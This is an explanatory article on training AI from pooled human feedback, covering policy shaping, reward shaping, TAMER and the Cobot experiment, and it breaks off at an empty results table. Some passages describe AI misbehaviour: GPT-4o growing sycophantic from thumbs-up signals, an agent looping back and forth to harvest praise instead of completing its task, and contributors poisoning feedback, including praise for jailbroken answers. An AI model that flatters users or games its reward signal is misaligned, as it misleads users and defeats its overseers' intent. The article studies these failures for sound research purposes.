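# Training AI on feedback pooled from many people: policy shaping, later methods and manipulation by contributors

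## What is shared human feedback, and how does a system learn from it?

Shared human feedback is the judgement of many people, pooled to train one AI system that others also use. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the company OpenAI, offers a simple case. A user can mark any of its answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made these clicks one of the signals on which it trained a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and by April 25 it had released that version to ChatGPT's users. Someone who had never touched either button now received answers that other people's clicks had helped to shape. (OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, because the model had become noticeably more flattering.)

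"Shared human feedback" describes this arrangement rather than a single algorithm. Developers have used several quite different learning methods within it, for game-playing programs as well as chatbots. A contributor is anyone whose judgement enters the pool; early papers use the terms "trainer" or "teacher". Contributors are usually only a small share of the people affected by the resulting system.

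### Learning from rewards in a small grid game

Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues used a game small enough to show all the parts, a version of Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose, which here consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and the remaining pellets. An action is a move up, down, left or right. The reward is a number the agent receives during play: +10 for a pellet, +500 for clearing the grid, −500 for losing, and −1 for each time step. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A beginner's policy might give each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, and learning should turn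 it into a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole game.

The reward for a single move is a poor guide, because most moves earn the same −1. Suppose that the last pellet lies two squares to the right and the ghost is far away. A step to the right costs one point and so does a step to the left. The difference lies in what can follow, and the action value captures it: the expected long-run reward of taking a given action in a given state and playing well from then on. In symbols,

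$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the action itself, $r_1$ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting that Griffith and colleagues chose, the step to the right has a value of −1 + 0.99 × (−1 + 10 + 500), or about 503. The step to the left makes the trip two moves longer and comes to about 491. So the better policy goes right, although the two moves look identical at the moment of choice.

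The agent starts with none of these numbers. In Q-learning, a common method for games of this size, it keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each move, it shifts the entry for that pair part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. This works, but slowly, and in many of the early games the agent tries moves that any onlooker could have ruled out.

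In Griffith and colleagues' set-up, a person watches the game and may label an action "right" or "wrong" after the agent takes it. Most earlier methods converted such labels into extra reward, but policy shaping treats them as direct evidence about which action is best. Either way, unlike the points set by the game's rules, the label depends on a person who may be inattentive, mistaken or lying.

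### From the grid to a language model

A language model produces text in reply to a prompt, which is whatever the user has typed. In *Training Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert applies the terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The prompt is the state, and the action is the whole response, even though the model generates it piece by piece. The policy is the language model itself, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

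Training a language model usually differs from the Pac-Man example in three ways. First, a move in Pac-Man leads to a new state and further moves, but a language model's episode usually ends with its response, and the next prompt comes from a dataset. There are no later rewards to add, so the action value is just the expected reward of that response. Second, no rule awards points for a good paragraph, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and use its scores in place of the game's points. Third, developers start with a model that has already learned to write from a very large body of text, rather than a policy that makes random moves. They then use the feedback to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, targeted set of data.

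According to OpenAI, the model receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Users' approval is one signal alongside others such as correctness and safety, and the weight of each signal affects the model's resulting behaviour. A thumbs-up therefore shifts the probabilities of responses slightly rather than dictating an answer. A language model uses the same internal parameters for every prompt, so feedback on one answer can also alter the answers to questions that the contributor never asked. In the Pac-Man table, by contrast, changing one entry leaves the others as they were until later play spreads the change to them.

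One example is Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. A policy that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company reports that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. It then became the default for Cursor's users, including those who had given no feedback.

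### Forms of feedback

Pressing the Tab key is about the least a person can contribute. Labelling an action "right" or "wrong" takes slightly more effort, as does giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These two kinds of feedback look alike in the data, but "right", as Griffith and colleagues define it, means that the action was the best one available, while a thumbs-up may mean only that the user was pleased. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, group both with numerical ratings, such as 1 to 10 scores, because in each case a person judges one piece of behaviour by itself.

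In a comparison, a contributor sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. This produces a preference pair, the most common type of data for fine-tuning language models. The method is popular because people are assumed to find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. However, a comparison doesn't measure absolute quality. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that both responses may be wrong, in which case the winner is only the less bad of the two. Some interfaces let contributors rate how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-step scale, but developers often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training on it.

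With a correction, the contributor supplies something better than what the system did. In the grid game that would be a different move, and in a chat it is often the user's next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts the negative reactions in real chat logs into four types: pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing it out without a correction, asking for clarification, and rephrasing the request. When a message fit more than one type, the annotators gave priority to the correction because they considered it the most informative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that comments in ordinary language are even more flexible, since they can concern a single word or a whole conversation. However, a developer then needs a way to translate them into a training signal.

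A system can also treat the absence of a reaction as feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. They labeled a response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's responses received a heart, so they raised the share to 10% in the training set of 1 million examples to give the reward model enough hearts to learn from. The few users who react have a large influence on such a system.

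### Who contributes, and what each person controls

Hired raters produce most of the feedback behind the best-known language models. Lambert describes how developers buy judgements from specialist vendors, with detailed written instructions and contracts that can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. If the developer supplies both the prompt and the responses, the rater controls only the label. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, the rater talks with the model and picks the better of two replies, and so controls the prompts as well. Raters who write example answers for an earlier stage of fine-tuning also control the text of those answers.

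Volunteers are a more mixed group. Visitors to Arena, a public website, put questions to two language models and vote for the better answer. They choose both the prompt and the label, although the votes serve mainly to compare models. Some forum moderators who took part in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) suggested that their communities could improve an automatic filter for abusive comments by marking what it had flagged wrongly. Such a community would supply the labels and, because its members also write the comments, would have some control over the text.

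An ordinary chatbot user controls only part of the feedback data. As Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM Hypnosis*, the user chooses the prompt and the label, such as a thumbs-up, but the model always writes the response. Most earlier studies of attacks on preference data assumed that the attacker chooses the response as well. That assumption fits someone who supplies finished training examples, but an ordinary user may be unable to carry out an attack that requires control of the response text.

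Still, the person who writes the prompt has much indirect influence over the text, because these models generally follow requests. It also matters when one person controls both the prompt and the label, even if nobody means any harm. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers to it. People may prefer answers that agree with them, a bias that someone with no stake in the question might not have.

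### Why feedback can be wrong

The simplest reason is that raters make mistakes, because they are tired, click the wrong button, or see two responses so similar that their choice is nearly random. Griffith and colleagues model this by assuming that the human knows the best action but that each label matches it only with probability $C$, called the consistency. Simulations of preference data often do something similar. In the best-known early example, as Metz and colleagues recall, the simulated raters mislabelled 10% of the time. Pooling helps if the errors are independent. If each label is right 80% of the time, the majority of three labels is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 99%. Errors that raters share do not cancel out. Raters tend to favour longer responses and to be swayed by the opening words, and pooling labels from a thousand raters with the same bias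 will reliably reproduce it.

Contributors can disagree honestly without anyone making a mistake. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a "true" reward may not exist where only subjective taste can settle which output is better. Suppose 60% of contributors like short answers and 40% like thorough ones. More labels will measure this split more precisely, but the 40% will still get a system trained against their wishes. Groups can also differ in what they want. Han and colleagues turned to users' reactions partly because hired experts who follow guidelines may not want what everyday users want.

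In strategic misreporting, a contributor exaggerates a real preference, aiming only to make the system suit them better. Suppose nine people have rated a style of answer at an average of 5 out of 10, and a tenth honestly thinks it deserves a 7. An honest rating moves the average to 5.2, but a false 10 moves it to 5.5, which is closer to what that person wants. Contributors like this one therefore have a reason to exaggerate whenever the system follows the average.

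Feedback poisoning means giving false feedback to change what the trained model does, often for other people. Contributors may reward a response they don't like. Hillel and colleagues give the example of a user who rewards a sentence about an invented animal, the "wag", so that the model will later present the animal to others as real. Poisoning can be hard to distinguish from the other cases. One of the forum moderators worried about "bad actors intentionally providing it bad data" and also about communities that would clear every comment they did not personally regard as hateful. Members of such a community might be sincere, or might be exaggerating to keep the filter away from their forum.

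A developer can seldom tell from a single label which of these is at work. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reproduces a real exchange in which a user praises a chatbot for answers obtained with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The user may have been delighted to get the answers, or may have hoped to teach the model to give more of them. Training on the praise would push the model in the same direction in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer has to look at what else that user asked for and rewarded.

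## In what ways can human feedback be combined with reinforcement learning?

Suppose a person watching the grid game labels Pac-Man's step towards the last pellet "right". A Q-learning agent receives a reward, updates its action values, derives a policy from them and picks a move, in that order. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, sort methods by the stage at which the label enters this sequence. The stage determines how far the label's effect spreads.

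If a person's feedback label is added to the reward, the agent treats it like points in a game, such as those for eating a pellet. Praise for one move then also raises the action values of the earlier moves that led to it.

A label can instead directly change the action value, which is the estimate for one action in one state, and leave all other estimates unchanged. Dorigo and Colombetti did this in 1994 by setting the discount factor to zero, so that a label counted only as a judgment of the action just taken.

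The last option is to use the feedback only when choosing an action, without changing the agent's estimates. Policy shaping and human intervention both work this way. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 method by Saunders and colleagues in which a person supervises the agent's training and blocks catastrophic actions. A classifier can then learn from the blocked actions to block similar ones by itself.

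### Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping against three existing methods. One was reward shaping, the traditional approach. The other two, action biasing and control sharing, came from the computer scientists Knox and Stone, who had tried eight ways of combining feedback with a game's own reward and found that these two consistently worked best.

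All three keep the same two tables, each with an entry for every pair of state and action. The table $H$ stores the teacher's feedback as $r_h$ for "right" and $-r_h$ for "wrong". The table $B$ sets how much influence the feedback has. Its entry for a pair goes up by a constant $b$ whenever the teacher labels that pair, and down by a constant $d$ at each time step when the teacher does not. The agent therefore relies on the teacher at first and later relies more on its own experience.

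Reward shaping adds the product of the two entries to the game's reward $R$:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + B[s,a] \cdot H[s,a]$$

Action biasing leaves the reward alone and adds the same product to the estimated action value at the moment of choice. The agent takes the action with the largest total:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left( \hat{Q}(s,a) + B[s,a] \cdot H[s,a] \right)$$

Control sharing hands the decision back and forth. With a probability set by $B$, the agent takes the action that the teacher has rated highest, and otherwise it follows its own policy:

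$$P\left(a = \arg\max_a H[s,a]\right) = \min(B[s,a],\, 1)$$

The methods respond differently to a mistaken label. In the earlier example, the step right had a value of about 503 and the step left about 491. Suppose the agent has already learned these values when the teacher accidentally marks the step left as correct. Griffith and colleagues set $b$ to 1 and $d$ to 0.001, and in Pac-Man they set $r_h$ to 100. Under action biasing, the step left scores 491 + 100 = 591, so the agent goes left. The bonus shrinks by 0.1 per time step, and after about 880 steps without another label it falls below the 12 points that separate the two moves. The agent then goes right again, because its own estimates never changed.

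With control sharing, the agent always goes left at first, and goes left about half the time after 500 steps. Changing $r_h$ from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference, because the method uses only the order of the entries in $H$. But at each step the agent follows either the teacher or its own estimates, and never weighs one against the other.

Reward shaping does the most lasting damage here because the extra 100 points go into the action values, both for the step left and for moves that lead to this square. Even after $B$ has faded, the agent needs more play to correct those values.

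The weak point of all three methods is that somebody has to choose the constants. Griffith and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for $r_h$ and kept the one that earned the most reward with perfect feedback. That choice doesn't carry over to worse feedback. In Pac-Man, action biasing with $r_h$ = 1,000 beat learning without feedback when 80% of the labels were correct and the teacher commented on half the moves. When only 55% were correct and the teacher labeled every move, the same setting did far worse than that baseline.

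The right values of the constants $b$ and $d$ depend on how long the game takes to learn. In Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, constants tuned on a four-by-four board had almost no effect on a six-by-six board, because the teacher's influence ran out before the agent had learned much. So a developer would have to retune the constants for each game and each quality of teacher, often without knowing how good the teacher is.

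### Cobot and its 254 trainers

Researchers used people's approval as a reward before they used these comparisons, and in one of the first experiments many people trained the same agent. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world whose users chatted, played and built objects together. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) report on its training from May 10 to October 10, 2000. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty users.

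Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sports or politics in one of four ways, comment on the mood in the room or introduce two users to each other. It also had two ways to start a "roll call", a local word game in which somebody announced a sentiment and everyone who shared it joined in. Users could respond with the commands "reward" and "punish". Cobot also counted some of the community's ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker signals of the same kind. It attributed all feedback that arrived before its next action to the latest one. This was sometimes wrong, because Cobot also answered questions, and a user might hug it for a good answer.

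The researchers chose to learn a separate set of values for each user rather than one set for the whole community. For each user, Cobot kept numerical weights that linked features of the situation, such as how busy the room was, to each of the nine actions. A positive weight made an action more likely when that feature was present. To choose an action, Cobot mixed the policies of the users in the room at the time.

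Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) give three reasons for this design in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*. Users had different tastes, so who was present mattered more than almost anything else. Feedback was scarce, and a single learner that had to track the presence or absence of some 250 people would have learned too slowly to keep them interested. The researchers also expected a few users to give far more feedback than the rest, and wanted to limit how much any one of them could change Cobot's behaviour.

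Cobot took 63,123 actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or about 5%. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and only 15 did so 50 times or more. One of those 15, whom the researchers call User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of the actions that received any.

User M loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned from their feedback chose them 99% of the time. A policy with no preferences would choose one of the two roll calls about 22% of the time. If Cobot took a plain average of the users' policies (the actual rule was more involved), it would choose a roll call about 41% of the time for a group of User M and three users without preferences. When User M left, the figure would drop back to 22%. In the logs, Cobot's behaviour similarly moved strongly towards User M's taste whenever User M was present, and became more even-handed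 afterwards.

User S, who gave 69 reactions, preferred comments on the mood of the room. The policy for this user chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Some preferences depended on the situation. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had already been several, and User P, who followed Cobot to its usually empty home, seemed to want different things there than in the Living Room. But for most users, the learned policy stayed close to chance because they had given too little feedback or their feedback showed no clear preference.

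Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would usually count as failure in reinforcement learning, but users were giving both fewer rewards and fewer punishments. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people grew tired of actions that were no longer new, and that satisfied users saw no need to keep saying so. User M and User S fit the second explanation, since both reacted less often although Cobot had learned what they liked. Bored and satisfied users can't be told apart from a log of rewards, because both give less feedback. When feedback is pooled over time, the people still reacting late in training may therefore differ from those who reacted at the start.

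The researchers never ran Cobot with a single shared set of values, and they noted that nobody could repeat an experiment in a living community. The case for a separate set for each user therefore depends on their reasoning and on the behaviour of a few devoted users. With separate sets, the system must also be able to identify who is present, and users who have never left feedback contribute no preferences of their own.

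### Predicting the teacher

With labels this scarce, an agent gains a lot if it can predict the labels the teacher would have given. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, does this. As Zhang and colleagues explain, TAMER assumes that the trainer has a stable rule that assigns −1, 0 or +1 to every action in every state. The agent fits a model of this rule, written $\hat{H}$, to the labels it has received. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval, so it needs no points from the game.

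Deep TAMER, published by Warnell and colleagues in 2018, uses a deep neural network for $\hat{H}$. The trainers in the study also attempted the task themselves, and the trained agent outperformed them. A person can evidently recognise a good move without being able to make it reliably, so the trainers' own skill need not limit the agent's.

In games that do award points, Knox and Stone combined the points with the predicted approval, for example by adding $\beta \hat{H}(s,a)$ to the reward and shrinking the weight $\beta$ over time. This is reward shaping again, but with predictions in place of recorded labels. The model predicts approval even in states that nobody has commented on, but it also spreads mistakes. A false label in a table affects one entry of $H$, while a fitted model can carry the error over to every state that looks similar.

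Prediction works only if the developer has understood what the labels mean, and people use a reward button in ways that reinforcement learning isn't designed to handle. In *Teachable Robots* (2008), Thomaz and Breazeal had untrained people teach a simulated robot a new task. The teachers used the reward signal both to judge what the robot had just done and to steer what it would do next. They gave more praise than criticism, perhaps as encouragement, and changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

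Each of these habits causes problems for the methods above. If a teacher sends a reward to encourage the next move, the agent credits it to the previous one. If a teacher praises effort, an action with a positive score may still be poor. If a teacher keeps adjusting their feedback, TAMER has no stable rule to find. COACH, a later method, therefore assumes that feedback depends on the agent's current policy.

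Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to suit its teachers. According to Griffith and colleagues, one change was an "undo" response, in which the robot updated its values after negative feedback and then returned to the previous state. Negative feedback now immediately affected what the robot did, but the robot still treated it as a reward.

### Circling for praise

An agent that treats praise as reward will try to collect as much praise as possible, and finishing the task may not be the best way to do that. The problem can arise even if every label is correct.

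Suppose Pac-Man is again two squares from the last pellet. The teacher marks the step towards it as "right" and doesn't comment on any other move. If $r_h$ is still 100 and, for simplicity, $B$ is 1, the step forward now earns −1 + 100 = 99. Taking the pellet from the next square earns 509 and ends the game. With the discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the pellet is worth 99 + 0.99 × 509, or about 603.

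The agent has another option, which is to step forward, step back and step forward again. The step back costs one point, so each round trip is worth 99 − 0.99 = 98.01. If the agent never stops, the total is

$$\frac{98.01}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 4{,}925$$

The policy with the highest value therefore moves back and forth between two squares and never eats the pellet. In this example, any bonus above about 12 points causes this. If the teacher also marked every step back as "wrong", the round trip would total −0.99 and looping would no longer be worthwhile. The loop therefore depends on the teacher giving no feedback on the steps back, which is common. In the actual method, $B$ also decays, so the incentive to loop fades unless the teacher gives new praise.

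Griffith and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments when feedback was infrequent or inconsistent with the best policy. In Frogger, the agent could get stuck in an endless loop whenever $r_h$ was above 1, so they had to set it to 1. In Pac-Man, they could use 100 only because Pac-Man's loops, in which it moved back and forth between neighbouring squares, ended when the ghost came close and drove it away. They warn that their results for reward shaping are misleading for this reason.

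### The potential-based condition

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe. Their condition requires a potential, written $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state. The bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ must then be

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential and has to pay them back when it leaves.

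In the loop, the starting square can have a potential of 0, the square beside the pellet 100, and the finished game 0. The step forward then earns a bonus of 0.99 × 100 − 0 = 99, almost the same as the teacher's praise, but the step back now earns 0.99 × 0 − 100 = −100. Because the step back comes one move later, it counts for 0.99 × −100 = −99, so the bonuses for the round trip add up to zero. The bonuses for going forward and taking the pellet also add up to zero. The only difference in total reward therefore comes from the game's own points, which are about 503 for finishing and −100 for moving back and forth forever, since the player loses one point per move.

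The same cancellation happens on any route. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over $n$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As play continues, the first term shrinks towards zero (or is zero, if the game has ended). This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy that starts from that state, so the bonus doesn't change the ranking of policies. The bonus still helps an agent that has just started learning, because the agent gets the 99 points immediately, long before it would learn from ordinary play how much the pellet adds to the value of the starting square.

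Griffith and colleagues describe the condition as both sufficient and necessary. It is necessary because any other form of bonus changes which policy is best in at least one game. The guarantee also requires the potential to stay the same, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but human feedback shifts during training. A person pressing a button can hardly meet these requirements. The teacher, or several teachers jointly, would have to take back every bonus, in the right amount, whenever the agent retreated, and keep to the same standard from the first game to the last.

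The guarantee also limits potential-based bonuses. They can speed up learning but cannot change its outcome, so they are useful only where the game's points already describe what people want. Cobot had no such points, and when the reward is zero everywhere, a potential-based bonus leaves every policy equally good, so User M would never have got more roll calls.

### Where reward still works well

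Developers kept using feedback as reward mainly because it can define the goal when nobody has written one down. A label that marks only the best action gives an agent something to copy in that state. A reward can also express degree, as when Cobot counted a hug for less than an explicit "reward". Because action values include later rewards, praise at the end of a long sequence also raises the values of the earlier actions that led to it, even if the teacher never commented on them.

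Even in the small Pac-Man game, action biasing and reward shaping both collected more reward on average than policy shaping when the feedback was moderately good. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing did well partly because its strong influence gave the agent an extra push towards the goal, and the labels came often enough to keep that push from causing harm.

Learning a reward also makes it possible to use people's judgements of stretches of behaviour rather than single actions. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues in which people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the behaviour they preferred. The method then fitted a reward function that gave the preferred clips higher total rewards. It needed feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. People could also judge the movements of simulated bodies very unlike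 their own, even though they could hardly have said whether any single action was right.

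## How does policy shaping turn "right" and "wrong" into behaviour?

If a method treats praise as reward, somebody has to decide how many points a "right" is worth. Griffith and colleagues avoided that decision by using the labels so far to estimate the probability that an action is the best one. Their algorithm, Advise, calculates this probability with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, then combines it with what the agent has learned from the game's points.

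### How likely is one action to be the best?

Suppose a teacher has labelled one move in one state several times, with $u$ "right" labels and $v$ "wrong" ones. Advise assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$, called the consistency, regardless of the other labels. If the move is the best one, the "right" labels are correct and the "wrong" ones are mistakes, so the probability of these labels is proportional to $C^u(1-C)^v$. If the move is not the best one, the "wrong" labels are correct, and the probability is proportional to $C^v(1-C)^u$.

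Before any label arrives, the calculation treats the two possibilities as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the move is the best as

$$\frac{C^u(1-C)^v}{C^u(1-C)^v + C^v(1-C)^u} = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta = u - v$ is the number of net votes. With $C = 0.8$, one net vote gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give about 0.985. A net vote of −1 gives 0.20.

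The probability depends only on the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels. Three "right" labels and no "wrong" ones give the same probability as ten "right" and seven "wrong". Each "wrong" exactly cancels one "right" because Advise takes $C$ as known, even though a teacher who contradicts themselves as often as in the second case is probably not correct 80% of the time. Silence has no effect, since the formula contains only labels that the teacher gave.

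### One best action in each state

The formula above considers each action separately and doesn't limit how many good actions a state can have. Advise assumes that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind, so "a yes to one action is a no to other actions", as Griffith and colleagues put it in a reply to their reviewers. Each label rules out more under this assumption, because there are only $n$ ways to pick a single best action from $n$ actions, but $2^n$ ways to divide them into good and bad.

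If action $a$ is the best, then every other action $j$ is not, and a "right" label on any of those is a mistake. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels in the state gives the feedback policy, written $\pi_F$:

$$\pi_F(a) \propto C^{\Delta_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_j}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": to get probabilities, the agent divides each action's weight by the sum of all the weights. The exponent on the right is the total of all net votes in the state minus $\Delta_a$. Since that total is the same for every action, it cancels in the division, and the formula becomes

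$$\pi_F(a) \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_a}$$

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) uses this simpler form of the Advise formula. Each net vote multiplies an action's odds against any other action by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 when $C = 0.8$.

In a Pac-Man state with four moves, a single "right" label on one move gives the moves weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1. The labelled move's probability therefore rises from 25% to 57%, and each of the others falls to 14%. The one-action formula gave 80% for the same label because it started from 50% instead of 25%.

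### The agent's own policy

An ordinary Q-learning table can't be combined directly with these probabilities because it doesn't show how sure the agent should be that one action is better than another. In the earlier example, it held only 503 for the step right and 491 for the step left. Griffith and colleagues therefore used a method from *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998), originally developed to help agents explore. The agent keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single number. The distribution is centred on the current estimate and narrows as the agent gains experience with that action.

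To obtain a policy, the agent repeatedly draws a random value from each action's distribution and notes which action has the highest value. Over many draws, the share in which an action has the highest value approximates the probability that it is the best. These shares form the agent's own policy, $\pi_R$. If the estimates of 503 and 491 each have a standard deviation of 20 points, the step right has the highest value in about 66% of the draws. After more play reduces the standard deviation to 5, that share rises to about 95.5%.

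Dearden and colleagues found that the method's simplest update rule narrows the distributions too fast, because it treats an estimate of future reward as if the agent had observed it. The agent can then settle on a poor action too early. Griffith and colleagues ran into the same problem and added a constant to the underlying learning method to keep the agent exploring. Advise needs only one number about the teacher, but they also had to tune this constant by hand for each game, to 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger.

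Choosing actions by their share of wins also performed worse than another strategy that Dearden and colleagues tried. In a maze where the agent collected flags, an agent using the share of wins scored about 130 points in the first 20,000 steps. Their best variant, which also estimated how much the agent could gain from learning more about an action, scored 818. But the share of wins is a probability that an action is best, and policy shaping needs such a probability to combine with the teacher's labels.

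### Why Advise multiplies the two policies

The agent acts on the product of the two policies:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_R(a) \times \pi_F(a)$$

Suppose Pac-Man has three possible moves, $C$ is 0.8, and the agent's own experience favours going right while the teacher's labels favour going up.

| Move | Net votes | Weight from labels | Agent's own policy | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
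| Up | 3 | 4³ = 64 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 0.86 |
| Right | 1 | 4¹ = 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Left | −1 | 4⁻¹ = 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 14.875, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The agent now goes up 86% of the time, compared with 20% on its own.

Bayes' rule also justifies the multiplication. Griffith and colleagues cite *Combining probabilities*, a technical note by the astronomers Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011) on combining separate measurements of an object to decide, for instance, whether it is a star or a quasar. Each measurement gives a probability for every class. The rule is to multiply these probabilities and divide by the prior, the probability that the class had before either measurement. Without the division, the prior would count twice. Advise starts with every action equally likely, so it can skip the division without changing the result.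 The division would matter if a developer had built the same initial hint, such as "going right is usually good", into both policies.

The rule also requires the two sources to be conditionally independent, which here means that once we know which action is best, the teacher's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's luck in the game. A person watching the screen could easily break this condition. If the ghost happens to catch Pac-Man after a sensible move, the teacher may label the move "wrong" because of the outcome. The agent has already lost 500 points for the same accident, so the product counts the bad luck twice.

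One of the paper's reviewers thought multiplication was too crude, because it gives both policies equal weight even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already account for reliability. An unreliable teacher produces a nearly flat feedback policy, and multiplying by a flat policy changes nothing. By contrast, averaging the agent's 0.5 probability of going right with a flat one-third would lower it to about 0.42, even though the teacher had contributed no information.

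### How C sets the teacher's influence

With the net votes and the agent's own policy from the example unchanged, different values of $C$ give very different behaviour:

| C | Factor per net vote | Up | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

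At 0.6, the labels make the agent almost as likely to go up as right, but do not overturn its own preference for going right. At 0.5, the labels carry no information, and the agent follows its own policy. Below 0.5, the labels count in reverse. If a teacher is correct only 20% of the time, a "right" is evidence that the move is bad. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, point out that a teacher who is always wrong is as helpful as one who is always right, if the agent knows which it has.

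$C$ does not depend on the game's points. If a designer multiplied every reward in Pac-Man by ten, action biasing would need a new value of $r_h$ to keep the same balance, but $C$ could stay at 0.8. This helps to answer another objection from the reviews, that Advise turns labels into values because $\Delta$ is a number. Griffith and colleagues replied that, although $\Delta$ is a number, it is never combined with the values inside the reinforcement learning algorithm.

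When a teacher keeps marking the step towards the pellet as "right", the agent becomes more likely to take that step from that square. The labels are not part of the reward, so the agent gains nothing by stepping back to hear "right" again. Bahrpeyma therefore classifies policy shaping as guidance that acts on the policy, separate from methods that add to or replace the reward.

A mistaken label also loses influence as the agent gathers evidence from its own play, without any decay constant. Suppose the agent's own policy gives the step to the right a probability of 66%, but the teacher accidentally marks the step to the left as correct. The mistake multiplies the odds of going left by four, so the agent now goes right just 33% of the time. Once more play has raised the policy's probability of going right to 95.5%, the same label still multiplies the odds of going left by four, but lowers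 that probability only to about 84%.

### The experiments of 2013

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in the five-by-five Pac-Man game and in Frogger on a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. The frog could move in four directions or stay still. It earned 500 points for crossing the road, lost 500 for being hit or landing in the water, and lost one point for each time step.

Before the experiments, a person marked the best action in every state by hand. The teacher was a program that commented on each of the agent's moves with probability $L$, the feedback likelihood, and made each comment correct with probability $C$. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers took ten points off the reward for all but one, so that every state had a single best action.

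Each learning curve was the average of 500 runs of 300 games. The results below show total reward on a scale where 0 is what Bayesian Q-learning earned without a teacher and 1 is apparently the most any method could have earned.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
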